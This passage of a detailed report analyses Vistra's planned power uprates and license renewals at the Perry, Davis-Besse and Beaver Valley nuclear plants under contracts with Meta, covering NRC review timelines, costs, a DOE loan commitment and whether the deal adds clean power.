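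At Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley, the planned increase is about 7 percent of the present heat limit, which by size alone could count as a stretch uprate. But Beaver Valley has already used much of its margin. In pressurized water plants, the limit is often set by the steam generators, the large heat exchangers that make the steam, and owners usually keep uprates below the power that would require replacing them. Fidlow finds that only a small portion of American pressurized water reactors have had extended uprates that took them past 110 percent of their original heat limit. Ginna in New York and Point Beach in Wisconsin are among them, so Beaver Valley's planned 117 percent has precedents but isn't routine.

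### Perry, step by step

Boiling water reactors like Perry have generally had more room to grow. Perry's uprate in 2000 added 179 MWt, or 5 percent, which gives the original limit:

179 ÷ 0.05 = 3,580 MWt.

The present limit is therefore about 3,759 MWt, and the planned increase would raise it to 4,357 MWt, or 121.7 percent of the original limit. The increase of 598 MWt would exceed the largest single increase in thermal power the NRC has approved, which was 579 MWt in 2002 for Clinton, an Illinois plant that has a separate contract with Meta.

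To estimate how much electricity the extra heat will produce, one can assume that Perry converts it as efficiently as it does now. The plant makes 1,268 MW from 3,759 MWt, a rate of 33.7 percent:

598 × 0.337 = about 202 MW.

Vistra has sold Meta 213 MW, so the remaining 11 MW must come from elsewhere, most likely better turbines. The NRC's conversion is slightly lower, at 197 MW, which would leave 16 MW. Either way, the reactor has to supply well over 90 percent of the increase. The remainder looks achievable, since Fidlow reports that modern blades alone can improve a turbine's performance by about 3 percent, or 38 MW at a plant of Perry's size. The remainder is also small enough that rounding could explain part of it, as could different assumptions about the weather, which affects a plant's output.

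Repeating the calculation for all four reactors gives about 394 MW from extra heat and 39 MW from efficiency. So roughly nine tenths of the new power Meta is buying depends on the NRC approving higher heat limits. Davis-Besse relies on efficiency more than the other reactors do, for about 15 of its 80 MW.

Vistra probably plans to reach Perry's target of 121.7 percent of original power by combining two kinds of uprate, as Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania did to reach almost 122 percent. The NRC accepts a generic report from General Electric, which designed the American boiling water reactors, as guidance for uprates to 120 percent. For Perry that would be 4,296 MWt. The planned limit is 61 MWt, or 1.4 percent, higher, which is about what an owner can gain from better flow measurement.

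Staying below 122 percent could also reduce the analysis Vistra has to do. In a severe loss of cooling, fuel pellets can break up, shift inside their metal tubes and escape if a tube bursts. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* reports that boiling water reactors below 122 percent won't have to address this problem in their applications if they keep their existing type of fuel, don't use it too intensively and adopt a particular operating range. Perry would be only about 11 MWt below that limit.

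### Why it takes until 2034

Much of this work can be done only while a reactor is shut down. Perry refuels every 24 months, so it will have only two or three refueling outages between December 2026 and its target date in late 2031. Vistra could shut the plant for longer or more often, but at $80 per MWh, each day offline would cost about $2.4 million in sales.

A large uprate can involve ten or more major modifications, and Fidlow notes that owners often spread them over several outages to keep each outage reasonably short. New fuel also has to wait for an outage, since it can be loaded only during refueling.

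Vistra has staggered the four projects, with one due each year from 2031 to 2034. It hasn't published the full order, but the application dates on the NRC's list suggest the order below. The review column uses the NRC's 12-month target for reviewing an extended uprate.

| Reactor | Application planned | Decision at the NRC's target pace | Likely start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Third quarter of 2029 | Third quarter of 2030 | Fourth quarter of 2031 |
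| Beaver Valley 2 | Third quarter of 2030 | Third quarter of 2031 | 2032 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | Third quarter of 2031 | Third quarter of 2032 | 2033 |
| Davis-Besse | Third quarter of 2032 | Third quarter of 2033 | Fourth quarter of 2034 |

In its January 8-K, Vistra expected the spending to begin in 2026 and continue through 2034, with less than 20 percent of the total spent by the end of 2028. The company was still working out the exact amounts and dates.

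So Vistra will probably still have most of the money left to spend when it files its first application in 2029. This is sensible, since it avoids paying for a large amount of new equipment before the NRC has approved the higher power. Vistra could also delay or abandon an uprate in 2029 without writing off most of the planned cost, although it might owe suppliers for canceled orders and face any penalties in the Meta contracts.

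### What Vistra has filed and ordered

Vistra hasn't yet applied to the NRC for any of the four uprates. For its planning list, the NRC asks owners when they expect to apply and how large an increase they want, so that it can have enough staff ready. Owners can change their plans, and the dates do slip. The expected date for the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, for example, moved from the third quarter of 2026 in the earlier version of the list to the second quarter of 2027 in the March version.

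If the NRC meets its 12-month target, Vistra will have more than a year between approval and the start of each uprate. However, the agency hasn't approved a stretch or extended uprate since 2017, and Fidlow warns that its staff have lost experience with them. *Powering Up*, an NRC conference session description, calls the new targets "significantly shorter than historical averages." Reviews of stretch and extended uprates used to take 12 to 16 months once an application was complete, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *New plant from old*, written when the NRC had approved 105 uprates (the total is now 172). The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025) examined the public records and found that review times, staff hours and costs had since increased significantly. Perry would still have almost a year to spare after a 16-month review, but it would miss its date if the review took more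 than about 27 months.

Vistra may benefit from applying late. Other owners plan more than 20 applications in 2027 and 2028, while Perry's is the only one planned for 2029. By then the NRC should have either returned to its earlier pace or built up a visible backlog.

The extra output also needs approval from PJM, which must check that the grid can carry it. Fidlow puts the typical wait for new generation in the United States at about five years from the first request to commercial operation, though some grid operators have begun to fast-track uprates.

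Equipment could constrain the uprates more than either review. Vistra doesn't appear to have announced any orders for them. On the February call, Moldovan described the 433 MW as "in process," which could mean anything from engineering studies to signed purchase orders. Fidlow interviewed suppliers and found waits of more than two years for main turbines, generators, large transformers, feedwater heaters and steam dryers, and backlogs of about five years for some equipment. A boiling water reactor like Perry will probably need a new steam dryer, the structure at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine.

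A component that takes five years to deliver would have to be on order already to arrive by late 2031. Vistra has more time to order most parts, but it can't leave all of them until the NRC's decision in 2030. Presumably, then, some of the spending before 2029 has to go to equipment. A large turbine or transformer order would be the best early evidence that Perry is on schedule.

### How earlier extended uprates turned out

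The NRC has approved 34 extended uprates, which account for about 4,000 MW, or half of all the capacity that American reactors have gained from uprates. Several of those reactors are similar in design to Perry, and Beaver Valley has already had an extended uprate, so Vistra isn't attempting a new kind of project.

In 2001 the NRC approved power increases of 17.8 percent for both reactors at Quad Cities in Illinois, but the faster steam then caused vibrations that cracked their steam dryers. Fidlow concludes that each plant has to analyze its own dryer for vibration and metal fatigue, and can't rely on results from a similar plant.

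Even a small uprate can fail because of its equipment. In January 2004 the NRC allowed Fort Calhoun in Nebraska to go from 1,500 to 1,524 MWt based on a more accurate flow meter, but the plant never used the increase. The owner learned that the meter might not be accurate enough, and the old limit was back in force by May, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Fidlow also reports that some badly executed uprates led to longer outages and more unplanned shutdowns. Higher temperatures, pressures and flows wear out equipment faster, so the plant needs more inspection and maintenance. If Perry's capacity factor fell from 92 to 89 percent after the uprate, the plant would lose about 389,000 MWh a year, almost a quarter of the uprate's expected gain. The capacity factor would have to fall to about 79 percent to cancel the gain. The industry has since collected its experience in guides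 and a database with more than 500 entries, which should help Vistra avoid known mistakes.

At Fidlow's figure of more than $3,000 per kilowatt, adding 433 MW would cost at least $1.3 billion. That minimum doesn't account for the condition of these particular plants. Turbines and transformers have also become harder to get, so the actual cost could be much higher.

### The $4.2 billion loan commitment

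On 5 October 2026 the Department of Energy made a conditional commitment to lend Vistra up to $4.2 billion, which would finance much of the uprate and modernization work at the three plants (*Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power*, 2026). The department expects the projects to add 433 MW, the same amount Meta has agreed to buy, and to support 20 years of operation beyond the reactors' existing licenses. The commitment also includes an option to finance possible uprates at Comanche Peak in Texas.

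The department hadn't paid anything out, although the headline used the word "investment". Before it can pay, Vistra has to meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions, and the two sides then have to sign the final loan documents. Constellation had reached that stage by November 2025, when the department closed a $1 billion loan for the restart at Three Mile Island, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025).

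The $4.2 billion is the most Vistra can borrow, and it covers modernization of the plants' existing capacity of roughly 4,000 MW as well as the uprates. The uprates' cost per kilowatt therefore can't be found by dividing $4.2 billion by 433 MW, which gives about $9,700, more than three times Fidlow's minimum. Some projects also serve both purposes. A new turbine, for example, can replace a worn one and handle more steam, and there is no single correct way to divide its cost between the two. The department hasn't said whether uprates at Comanche Peak would come out of the same $4.2 billion.

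The full cost of the work at the three plants could also exceed $4.2 billion, because a loan usually covers only part of a project and the owner pays the rest.

Vistra's own forecasts suggest that the uprates cost much less than $4.2 billion. On the estimates above, they should earn $270 million to $378 million a year before interest and tax. If Vistra spent $4.2 billion for 20 years of those earnings, its return would be only about 2.5 to 6.4 percent a year. That leaves out tax credits and anything the extra capacity earns after the contracts end, and low-interest federal debt would raise the return on Vistra's own money. Even with these, the return would be unlikely to reach the mid-teens, which Vistra told investors it expected to meet or exceed. Vistra's calculation even includes some life-extension work that it had planned to do anyway. A large part of the $4.2 billion is therefore probably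 for keeping the existing reactors running, or is money that Vistra may never borrow.

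## License extensions and how they fit the contracts

A reactor can run only while it has an NRC license, and Davis-Besse's license expires less than halfway through the plant's 20-year contract with Meta. Vistra needs an extension to deliver the rest of the power, and it didn't have one when it announced the contracts in January. It said it would "now begin planning" for extensions at all three plants, which is an early step in a process that takes years.

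### From 40 years to 80

American reactors start with a 40-year license, which the NRC can extend by 20 years at a time. Nearly all of the country's 94 commercial reactors have had one extension, according to the Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026). A second extension, called a subsequent license renewal, takes a reactor from 60 years to 80. An owner could ask for a third, because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the NRC's rules limit the number of renewals, according to the Federal Register's *Renewing Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses Environmental Review* (2024).

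The NRC says the original 40-year limit on reactor licenses came from "antitrust and financial reasons," according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The limit was never an estimate of how long a reactor can safely run.

All four of Vistra's reactors in PJM have had their first license renewal. Beaver Valley 1 can now run until 2036 and Beaver Valley 2 until 2047. The NRC extended Davis-Besse's license in 2015, and it expires on 22 April 2037, according to the Toledo Blade. Perry's renewal was the last, and Vistra (2025) announced the NRC's approval in July 2025, two years after the application. Perry's original license would have expired on 7 November 2026, a few weeks before the plant was due to start selling to Meta, but it now runs until 7 November 2046.

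### What the NRC reviews

The NRC reviews safety and environmental effects separately. The safety review is mostly about aging. It concentrates on parts that don't move and that owners don't routinely replace, since ordinary maintenance and inspections already cover moving parts such as pumps.

Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) identifies the condition of steel, concrete and cables as the main test for an 80-year license. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel of the reactor vessel more brittle, and replacing a vessel is hardly practical. The concrete around the reactor can crack or weaken. Heat and radiation harden the insulation on electrical cables, some of which have to work during an accident.

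The owner has to give reasonable assurance that it will manage the effects of aging, but doesn't have to show that they won't occur. Perry's application for its first renewal had more than 1,600 pages on aging and listed 44 programs for monitoring and controlling it. Owners also have to revisit calculations that assumed a fixed lifetime, such as how often a pipe can heat up and cool down before metal fatigue becomes a problem. The NRC requires the application to include a summary of these calculations and any changes to the plant's operating limits that aging makes necessary. To speed up the process, the agency publishes a catalog of aging programs it considers adequate, so an owner who adopts them has less to justify.

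In its environmental review, the NRC analyzes some effects, such as radiation doses to workers and the public, once for the whole country because it expects them to be much the same at every plant. The application then has to address the effects that vary from site to site. A federal appeals court upheld the use of a generic analysis in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

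The NRC leaves it to the states and, to some extent, FERC to decide whether anyone needs the electricity and what it should cost. A license renewal therefore isn't evidence that PJM needs the plant, and having Meta as a customer shouldn't help Vistra get a license renewed.

### The licenses against the contract terms

The table compares each license with a 20-year sale that begins when Vistra expects to start delivering power. For the uprates, it uses the likely start dates given earlier.

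| Sale to Meta | Expected start | End of 20 years | License expires | Part of term after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, existing output | December 2026 | December 2046 | November 2046 | About 1 month |
| Davis-Besse, existing output | December 2027 | December 2047 | April 2037 | About 10 years 8 months |
| Perry uprate | Late 2031 | Late 2051 | November 2046 | About 5 years |
| Beaver Valley 2 uprate | 2032 | 2052 | 2047 | About 5 years |
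| Beaver Valley 1 uprate | 2033 | 2053 | 2036 | About 17 years |
| Davis-Besse uprate | Late 2034 | Late 2054 | April 2037 | About 17½ years |

Perry's license covers practically the whole sale of its existing output. Davis-Besse's covers nine years and four months of a 20-year sale. If both plants run equally well, the uncovered years at Davis-Besse account for

(908 × 10.67) ÷ (2,176 × 20) = about 22 percent

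of all the existing output Meta has agreed to buy.

The dates for the uprates are less certain, because Vistra hasn't said how it counts their 20 years. Each uprate may have its own 20-year term, as in the table, or the extra output may be added to the sale of the plant's existing output and end with it. In that case, Meta would get Perry's extra 213 MW for about 15 years and Davis-Besse's extra 80 MW for about 13. Beaver Valley's uprate would still need its own dates, since Meta isn't buying any of that plant's existing output.

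Either way, the uprates at Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley 1 make little sense without renewals. Davis-Besse would have about two and a half years left on its license after its uprate. At the $77 to $108 per MWh estimated earlier, the extra 80 MW would earn $50 million to $70 million a year, or no more than about $175 million before the license expired. The uprate would cost at least $240 million, based on Fidlow's minimum of $3,000 per kilowatt.

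The result for Beaver Valley 1 is similar. If the plant's two reactors split their 140 MW equally, the 70 MW uprate at Beaver Valley 1 would earn at most about $183 million in three years and cost at least $210 million. The two uprates make up 150 of the 433 MW, so about a third of the new power depends on Vistra being confident enough of a renewal to spend the money. Perry and Beaver Valley 2 would have around 15 licensed years left, which should be enough to recover the cost at Fidlow's figure.

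Renewing each reactor's license once more would cover every sale in the table. Beaver Valley 1 could then run until 2056, Davis-Besse until 2057, Perry until 2066 and Beaver Valley 2 until 2067. Burke seems to have been referring to these dates in February, when he told investors that the contracts gave Vistra the financial backing to extend operations "into the 2050s and 2060s," as World Nuclear News reported.

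### When Vistra plans to apply

Five days after announcing the contracts, Vistra told the NRC when it plans to apply for license extensions. The letter, *Notice of Intent to Pursue Subsequent License Renewal Applications* (Kruegel, 2026), makes no new regulatory commitments, so Vistra can still change the dates or decide not to apply.

Vistra doesn't appear to have filed any of the applications yet. The table shows the planned filing date for each, the decision date if the NRC meets its 18-month goal, and the due date for the matching uprate application.

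| Reactor | Renewal application | Decision after 18 months | Uprate application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | July–September 2027 | Early 2029 | Third quarter of 2029 |
| Beaver Valley 2 | July–September 2028 | Early 2030 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | July–September 2028 | Early 2030 | Third quarter of 2031 |
| Davis-Besse | July–September 2029 | Early 2031 | Third quarter of 2032 |

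Vistra plans to apply to extend Perry's license first and Davis-Besse's last, even though Perry's lasts until 2046. It could hardly apply for Perry any sooner. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, an owner can't apply more than 20 years before the current license expires, which rules out Perry until 7 November 2026.

The order of the uprates probably explains the rest. On this schedule, before Vistra applied to raise a reactor's power, it would know whether that reactor can run for another 20 years. Much of the work for Perry's first renewal is also recent enough to reuse.

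If Vistra renews a license before an uprate, it would have to check afterward that its aging calculations still hold, because a reactor at higher power generally exposes its vessel to more neutrons. The owner of Florida's St Lucie plant did the uprates first, raising each of the two reactors from about 853 MW to 1,002 MW in 2012 and applying for second renewals in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC clears St Lucie 1 and 2 for 80-years operation*. Both reactors have now received them, so a large uprate doesn't rule out an 80-year license.

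The January letter also replaced one from November 2024, in which Vistra told the NRC that it intended to seek second renewals for two plants it didn't name. NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*, last updated in July 2025, listed those applications for early and late 2028. In the new letter, Vistra names three plants and describes one as an addition, without identifying which. Vistra had therefore already given notice for two of the three plants when it announced in January that it would "now" begin planning, which matters for judging whether the contracts prompted the renewals.

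### What happens if a review runs late

A slow NRC review won't force a plant to close if its owner filed a "sufficient" renewal application at least five years before the license expires. Under the federal rule *Effect of timely renewal application* (eCFR), the existing license then stays in force until the NRC makes its final decision. An incomplete application may not qualify.

The deadline for Davis-Besse is 22 April 2032, more than two and a half years after Vistra plans to apply. The deadline for Beaver Valley 1 falls in 2031, at least two years after its planned application. If Vistra missed a deadline and the NRC hadn't decided by the time that reactor's license expired, the reactor would lose this automatic protection.

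The renewal rules may change before Vistra files. In July 2026 the NRC proposed allowing renewals of up to 40 years and dropping the 20-year limit on early applications, according to POWER Magazine. NRC chairman Ho Nieh hoped the commission would review the final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the rule takes effect in time, Vistra might be able to ask for more than 20 years at Perry. That would make little difference to Meta, since a 20-year renewal would already outlast the contracts.

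The NRC is also rewriting its environmental rules, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*. Vistra's later applications are the most likely to fall under both sets of new rules, if the new rules survive any challenges.

### The record of second renewals

By June 2026, 25 reactors at 13 plants had received second license renewals, and Joule Post gave the same total in late November. The NRC approved 16 of these renewals in the 18 months to June. It approved every application that was under review in July 2025 within a year.

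Some reviews have been delayed. The NRC renewed the licenses for Turkey Point in Florida after 22 months and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after 20. In February 2022, the commissioners ruled that the generic environmental study behind several reviews hadn't considered operation beyond 60 years. The decision affected six plants, including Turkey Point and Peach Bottom, which already had their renewed licenses. The staff didn't finish a new study until August 2024. Renewal took four years for North Anna in Virginia and nearly as long for Oconee in South Carolina.

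Reviews have become faster since then. NRC (2026) announced in April that it had renewed the license of H.B. Robinson 2 in South Carolina, in its fastest renewal review ever. The application had arrived on 1 April 2025, less than 13 months earlier. NRC's *License Renewal Roadmap* describes some of the changes, such as relying more on earlier reviews and using AI to help streamline the safety evaluation. It also recommends that owners space their applications so that one arrives every three months.

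So an 18-month review looks realistic for Vistra, though another legal mistake or a rush of applications could add years. Even a four-year review would finish before the licenses at Beaver Valley 1 and Davis-Besse expired, but Vistra would still be waiting for a decision when it was due to apply for the uprates, and perhaps when it had to order equipment.

The record is less informative about the cost of renewal, because owners choose which reactors to put forward and may never apply if they expect expensive repairs. For a merchant plant, that decision depends heavily on future power prices.

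### Davis-Besse's vessel head and shield building

Davis-Besse has the most troubling safety history of the three plants. In March 2002, workers found a large cavity in the head of its reactor vessel, the steel lid on top. Boric acid from leaking reactor water had eaten through about six inches of steel. In one place, only a thin stainless-steel lining remained to hold back the high-pressure water, which it was not designed to do.

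The plant stayed shut for two years while its owner replaced the head and the NRC examined how the company and the agency's own inspectors had missed the damage. The NRC later fined the operator $5.45 million. The owner installed another new head in 2011. Whether the plant's staff will find damage early still matters to a renewal, because an aging program depends on the quality of its inspections.

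During the 2011 replacement, workers cutting through the shield building, the thick concrete structure around the steel containment vessel, found cracks in the concrete. The owner concluded that moisture had entered the unsealed walls during the blizzard of 1978 and frozen there. Later inspections found that some cracks had grown.

Opponents of Davis-Besse's first renewal argued that the cracks made the building unfit for another 20 years. An NRC licensing board refused to hold a hearing on the issue. The agency accepted the owner's analysis that the building could still perform its function, and the owner committed to a crack-monitoring program. The first renewal runs until 2037. For a second, Vistra will have to show that it can manage the same concrete until 2057. By then it will have many more years of measurements, which could support or weaken its case.

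### The challenge to Perry's renewal

Two groups, Ohio Nuclear-Free Network and Beyond Nuclear, challenged Perry's first renewal in November 2023. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board agreed that they had standing because they represented people living between about 4 and 17 miles from the plant. But in March 2024 it ruled that none of their objections qualified for a hearing (*Memorandum and Order*, 2024).

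The groups withdrew their first objection, about the analysis of severe accidents. Their second was that Ohio could buy power from elsewhere and that Perry's output was "redundant and not needed." Energy Harbor had rejected that alternative because coal plants were closing, replacement generation could harm the environment, and the company expected purchased power to be less reliable. The board found that the groups hadn't disputed any of these reasons or shown why the environmental report needed an economic comparison.

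Their third objection concerned tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can escape in leaking water. The groups wanted more analysis of past and future leaks, of health risks, and of how tritium might interact with chemicals used to kill organisms in the plant's water systems. The board answered each part:

- Energy Harbor had described past releases as the rules required. The groups hadn't shown that one more recent release would change the outcome.
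- The application already had programs for managing aging pipes, and the groups could point to no rule requiring an environmental analysis of possible future leaks.
- They had no data showing that tritium and the chemicals were more harmful together.
- The NRC had already dealt with radiation doses in its generic study. Challenging that would have required a waiver, which the groups hadn't requested.

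Most of these answers concern what a challenger must show to get a hearing. The board dismissed the claim that leaks at Perry would get worse as speculation, without taking evidence on it. Terry Lodge, the groups' lawyer, argued that a hearing would let the groups examine the evidence more closely than the NRC's staff might, according to Canary Media's *Federal agency, Energy Harbor seek to keep citizen groups out*. Diane Curran, a nuclear lawyer who wasn't involved in the case, called the agency's hearing rules and standards "very restrictive."

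Judging by this case, opponents of a second renewal are unlikely to get a hearing by raising general doubts about old reactors. They would have a better chance with a specific fault in the application, backed by measurements or an expert.

Beaver Valley 1, the oldest of the four reactors, already has aging questions to settle under its present license. In July 2026, Vistra asked to wait 22 years instead of 20 between certain inspections of the reactor vessel (Kristophel, 2026, *Request to Extend Certain Reactor Vessel Inspections From 20 to 22 Years*). A day later, it told the NRC that it was departing from industry guidance for handling inspection results for some flexible metal supports inside the vessel (Kristophel, 2026, *Notification of Deviation from MRP-227, Revision 1-A, Section 7.5*). Neither letter shows that the reactor can't run for 80 years, but Vistra's renewal application will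 have to address the vessel and its internal parts.

### If Vistra doesn't get a renewal

Given its record, the NRC seems unlikely to refuse a renewal. Vistra could also decide not to apply, or withdraw an application if the necessary repairs became too expensive. The companies haven't disclosed whether the contracts oblige Vistra to seek renewals.

If the NRC refused a renewal before the existing license expired, the reactor could normally run until the expiry date. If the NRC refused after that date, while the reactor was running under the rule for timely applications, the reactor would lose the rule's protection when the decision became final.

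It is also unclear what Vistra would then owe Meta. The sale from Davis-Besse might end with the plant's license, or Vistra might have to pay compensation or supply power, not necessarily nuclear, from elsewhere on the PJM grid. The termination rights in the January 8-K concern the uprates, and Vistra doesn't say whether a failed renewal would trigger them. If the sale ends with the license, Meta can count on Davis-Besse's existing output for a little over nine of the 20 years it agreed to.

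## Whether the contracts add clean power

A power contract adds clean power when it leads to output that would not have existed without it. That extra output is the contract's additionality. To work it out, one compares what the plants produce under the contract with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the two companies had never signed:

additional output = output with the contract − output without it.

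Nobody can observe how much power the plants would have produced without the contracts, so it has to be inferred from the plants' finances, Vistra's plans before the deal and what owners of similar reactors are doing. The answer may also differ between parts of the sale, since Perry could have kept running without Meta while its uprate did not go ahead.

### The sale in three parts

At a capacity factor of 92 percent, and with a full 20-year term for every megawatt, Meta is buying

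2,609 × 8,760 × 0.92 × 20 = about 421 million MWh,

or 421 terawatt-hours (TWh). The table splits that total by what the power depends on.

| Part of the sale | Output over 20 years | Share of total | It is additional if, without Meta, |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing output under current licenses | 272 TWh | 65% | Perry or Davis-Besse would have closed early |
| Existing output after those licenses expire | 79 TWh | 19% | Vistra would have let the licenses lapse |
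| Uprates | 70 TWh | 17% | Vistra would not have built them |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Almost all of the 79 TWh comes from Davis-Besse, whose license ends in 2037. About 32 of the 70 TWh from uprates would also come after the current licenses expire, so generating that power would require both an uprate and a license renewal.

### The case that Meta's money matters

Supporters of the contracts argue that the plants were at risk of closing, that long-term revenue from Meta removes that risk, and that Vistra can then invest money it would otherwise have held back. In the January announcement, Vistra chief executive Jim Burke said the contracts "ensure" that all three plants keep running for decades, and that Meta's commitment gives the company "the certainty needed to invest."

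The last step doesn't depend entirely on the others. Even if the plants were in no danger of closing, the uprates could still require Meta's money.

Burke's claim is hardest to accept for Beaver Valley. Meta is buying only the 140 MW that uprates should add there, which would be 7 percent of the enlarged plant's capacity. A purchase that small can't do much to keep two reactors open, yet Vistra plans to apply to run both for another 20 years.

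### Were the Ohio plants still in danger?

In March 2019 PJM's market monitor listed Perry and Davis-Besse among three nuclear plants that faced market signals to retire, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2019). The monitor, Joseph Bowring, said the only plants not expected to cover their avoidable costs were those with a single reactor. At such plants, one reactor's revenue has to cover the whole cost of the site's security force, control room staff and management. Generating costs in 2022 averaged $41 per MWh at single-reactor plants and $29 at plants with more than one, according to industry figures that the Treasury Department and IRS (2025) cited in a rule on hydrogen tax credits.

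Reactors in this position have closed before. American owners retired 10,800 MW of nuclear capacity between 2013 and 2022, including the remaining reactor at Three Mile Island, in PJM, which shut down in 2019 for economic reasons. The Treasury also cited a 2023 comparison of nine energy models in the journal *Science*, which found an uncertain but significant risk of further nuclear retirements in the long run. *Carbon Abatement Value of Existing Clean Generators* (2025), a study by the consultancy Brattle, concludes that the viability of merchant reactors can depend on whether their owners are paid for the power being clean.

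But "can depend" leaves open what happens when energy and capacity prices are high, and they have risen since 2019. The estimates above, based on Vistra's forecasts, imply that the Ohio plants' existing output would earn at least $52 per MWh without Meta. That is $11 more than the 2022 average cost of a single-reactor plant, or about $193 million a year for Perry and Davis-Besse together. The margin is rough because costs have risen since 2022, these two plants may be more expensive than average, and the $52 assumes that Meta pays the same price for old and new output. Still, only a large error would turn the margin into a loss big enough to close a plant.

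The grid also no longer has the spare capacity it had in 2018, when PJM was prepared to let all four reactors retire. PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) shows that the July 2025 capacity auction, together with capacity that some utilities supply for themselves, secured 146,244 MW, just 139 MW more than PJM needed for reliability. Davis-Besse alone has more than six times that margin. When supply is this tight, a plant that can stay open is paid well to do so. Burke expects this to last, and told investors in February, 10 months before Vistra's first sale to Meta, that growing demand meant "the economics of existing generation assets will improve on a sustained basis."

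The owners' actions before the deal fit with this. They ran Perry and Davis-Besse for years after the Ohio subsidy collapsed, Vistra bought the plants to run them, and Perry's owners spent two years getting its license extended to 2046. An owner expecting to close Perry soon would have had little reason to seek the extension.

The argument that Meta is keeping a nuclear plant open is stronger for its earlier contract with Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois. Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA*, a law firm's summary, says that Clinton was due to close in 2017 and that state payments for carbon-free power let it keep running through 2027. Meta's contract begins as those payments run out. Perry and Davis-Besse have no expiring state subsidy for Meta to replace, because customers never paid the one Ohio promised.

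Burke also said that selling the existing output to Meta "won't require any additional spend." This is consistent with the sale changing nothing physical at the plants, but it doesn't prove that, because an unprofitable plant may need only more income to stay open. For the existing output, the remark does rule out the investment step in the supporters' argument, so any additional clean power has to come from preventing a closure.

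### The federal credit for existing reactors

A federal tax credit that pays existing reactors more when their revenue falls makes a closure before 2033 even less likely. Congress created it in 2022, after the closure threats at the three plants. The basic rate in the U.S. Code's *Zero-emission nuclear power production credit* is 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $3 per MWh. Owners who meet federal wage requirements get five times as much, according to the IRS's *Zero-Emission Nuclear Power Production Credit*, so the full credit is $15 per MWh.

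The credit shrinks as the plant earns more. Under the U.S. Code, the basic rate falls by 16 percent of whatever the plant receives above $25 per MWh. If R is its receipts per MWh, the credit for an owner who meets the wage rules is

5 × [3 − 0.16 × (R − 25)] = 15 − 0.8 × (R − 25).

This reaches zero when R is $43.75.

| Market receipts per MWh | Tax credit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15 | $35 |
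| $25 | $15 | $40 |
| $30 | $11 | $41 |
| $40 | $3 | $43 |
| $43.75 | $0 | $43.75 |
| $52 | $0 | $52 |

The plant's total income therefore stays at $40 or more as long as the market pays at least $25. That minimum is close to the $41 average cost of a single-reactor plant. At market receipts of $30, Perry and Davis-Besse would together collect about $193 million a year in credits, compared with the $150 million that Ohio's subsidy was meant to provide. The figures in the table are for 2024. Both the basic rate and the $25 threshold rise with inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

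So a return to 2019 prices would not by itself bring back that year's crisis. Vistra's finance chief, Kris Moldovan, told investors in February that the company relies on the credit as "downside protection."

The credit also changes what Meta's money does if prices fall. A plant selling at $75 or more per MWh, as Perry probably will, earns too much to receive any credit. In a slump, part of Meta's payments would therefore replace federal money that would have supported the plant anyway. (This assumes that the tax authorities count the payments as receipts from electricity, which could depend on how the contracts are settled.)

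### What the contracts protect after 2032

The credit covers tax years that begin before 1 January 2033. Perry's sale to Meta runs for about 14 years beyond that and Davis-Besse's for about 15. The supporters' second step is most convincing for those later years, because a long contract can protect a plant from low prices after the credit ends. Burke made a similar point in February when he described Vistra's contracted earnings as "more insulated from changes with tax policy."

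The amount of existing output the contracts save depends on how likely the two Ohio plants were to close without them. If both were certain to close at the end of 2032, the contracts would save about 253 TWh. If the chance of that was 10 percent (an invented figure), the expected saving would be about 25 TWh, or 6 percent of all the power Meta is buying under the contracts.

A small chance of closure can therefore matter, but it shouldn't be counted as if the plants had been about to close. A contract protects a plant well against low power prices. It also makes an expensive repair easier to justify, because the plant has more to gain from running, but a bad enough defect could still end the sale of power.

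### Would Vistra have built the uprates anyway?

The uprates are the most likely source of new power. Perry's is meant to increase the reactor's output by 17 percent, but the owner has to commit money to the work years before it can sell the extra electricity. Stacey Doré, Vistra's strategy chief, told analysts in February that the deal with Meta combined a purchase of existing output with funding for new megawatts.

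Meta's price should considerably raise the return on the uprates. At the low end of the earlier estimates, each megawatt-hour would earn $77 from Meta, after running costs, and about $52 in the market. Each kilowatt of new capacity would produce 8.06 MWh a year, so it would earn about $621 from Meta or $419 in the market. If the work costs $3,000 per kilowatt, Fidlow's minimum, annual earnings would be 21 percent of the cost with Meta and 14 percent without. If it costs $4,500, they would be 14 percent and 9 percent.

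These percentages are before interest and tax and ignore the years of construction, so they can't be compared directly with the mid-teens return that Vistra requires on its own money. They do show that the answer depends on what the uprates cost. Cheap uprates might have been worth building at market prices, while more expensive ones would probably have needed a customer willing to pay extra. Price certainty also matters, because an uprate finished in 2034 has to earn back its cost in markets that nobody can forecast well.

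Moldovan said the 433 MW that Meta has agreed to buy are "in process." Vistra has also identified about 200 MW of possible uprates at Comanche Peak in Texas, but it has announced no buyer for them, and Moldovan described them as a future opportunity that still needs work. We would expect this difference if Vistra waits for a customer before it commits to an uprate. But Comanche Peak is in a different market, and the engineering there may be less advanced.

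#### Evidence that Vistra was already interested

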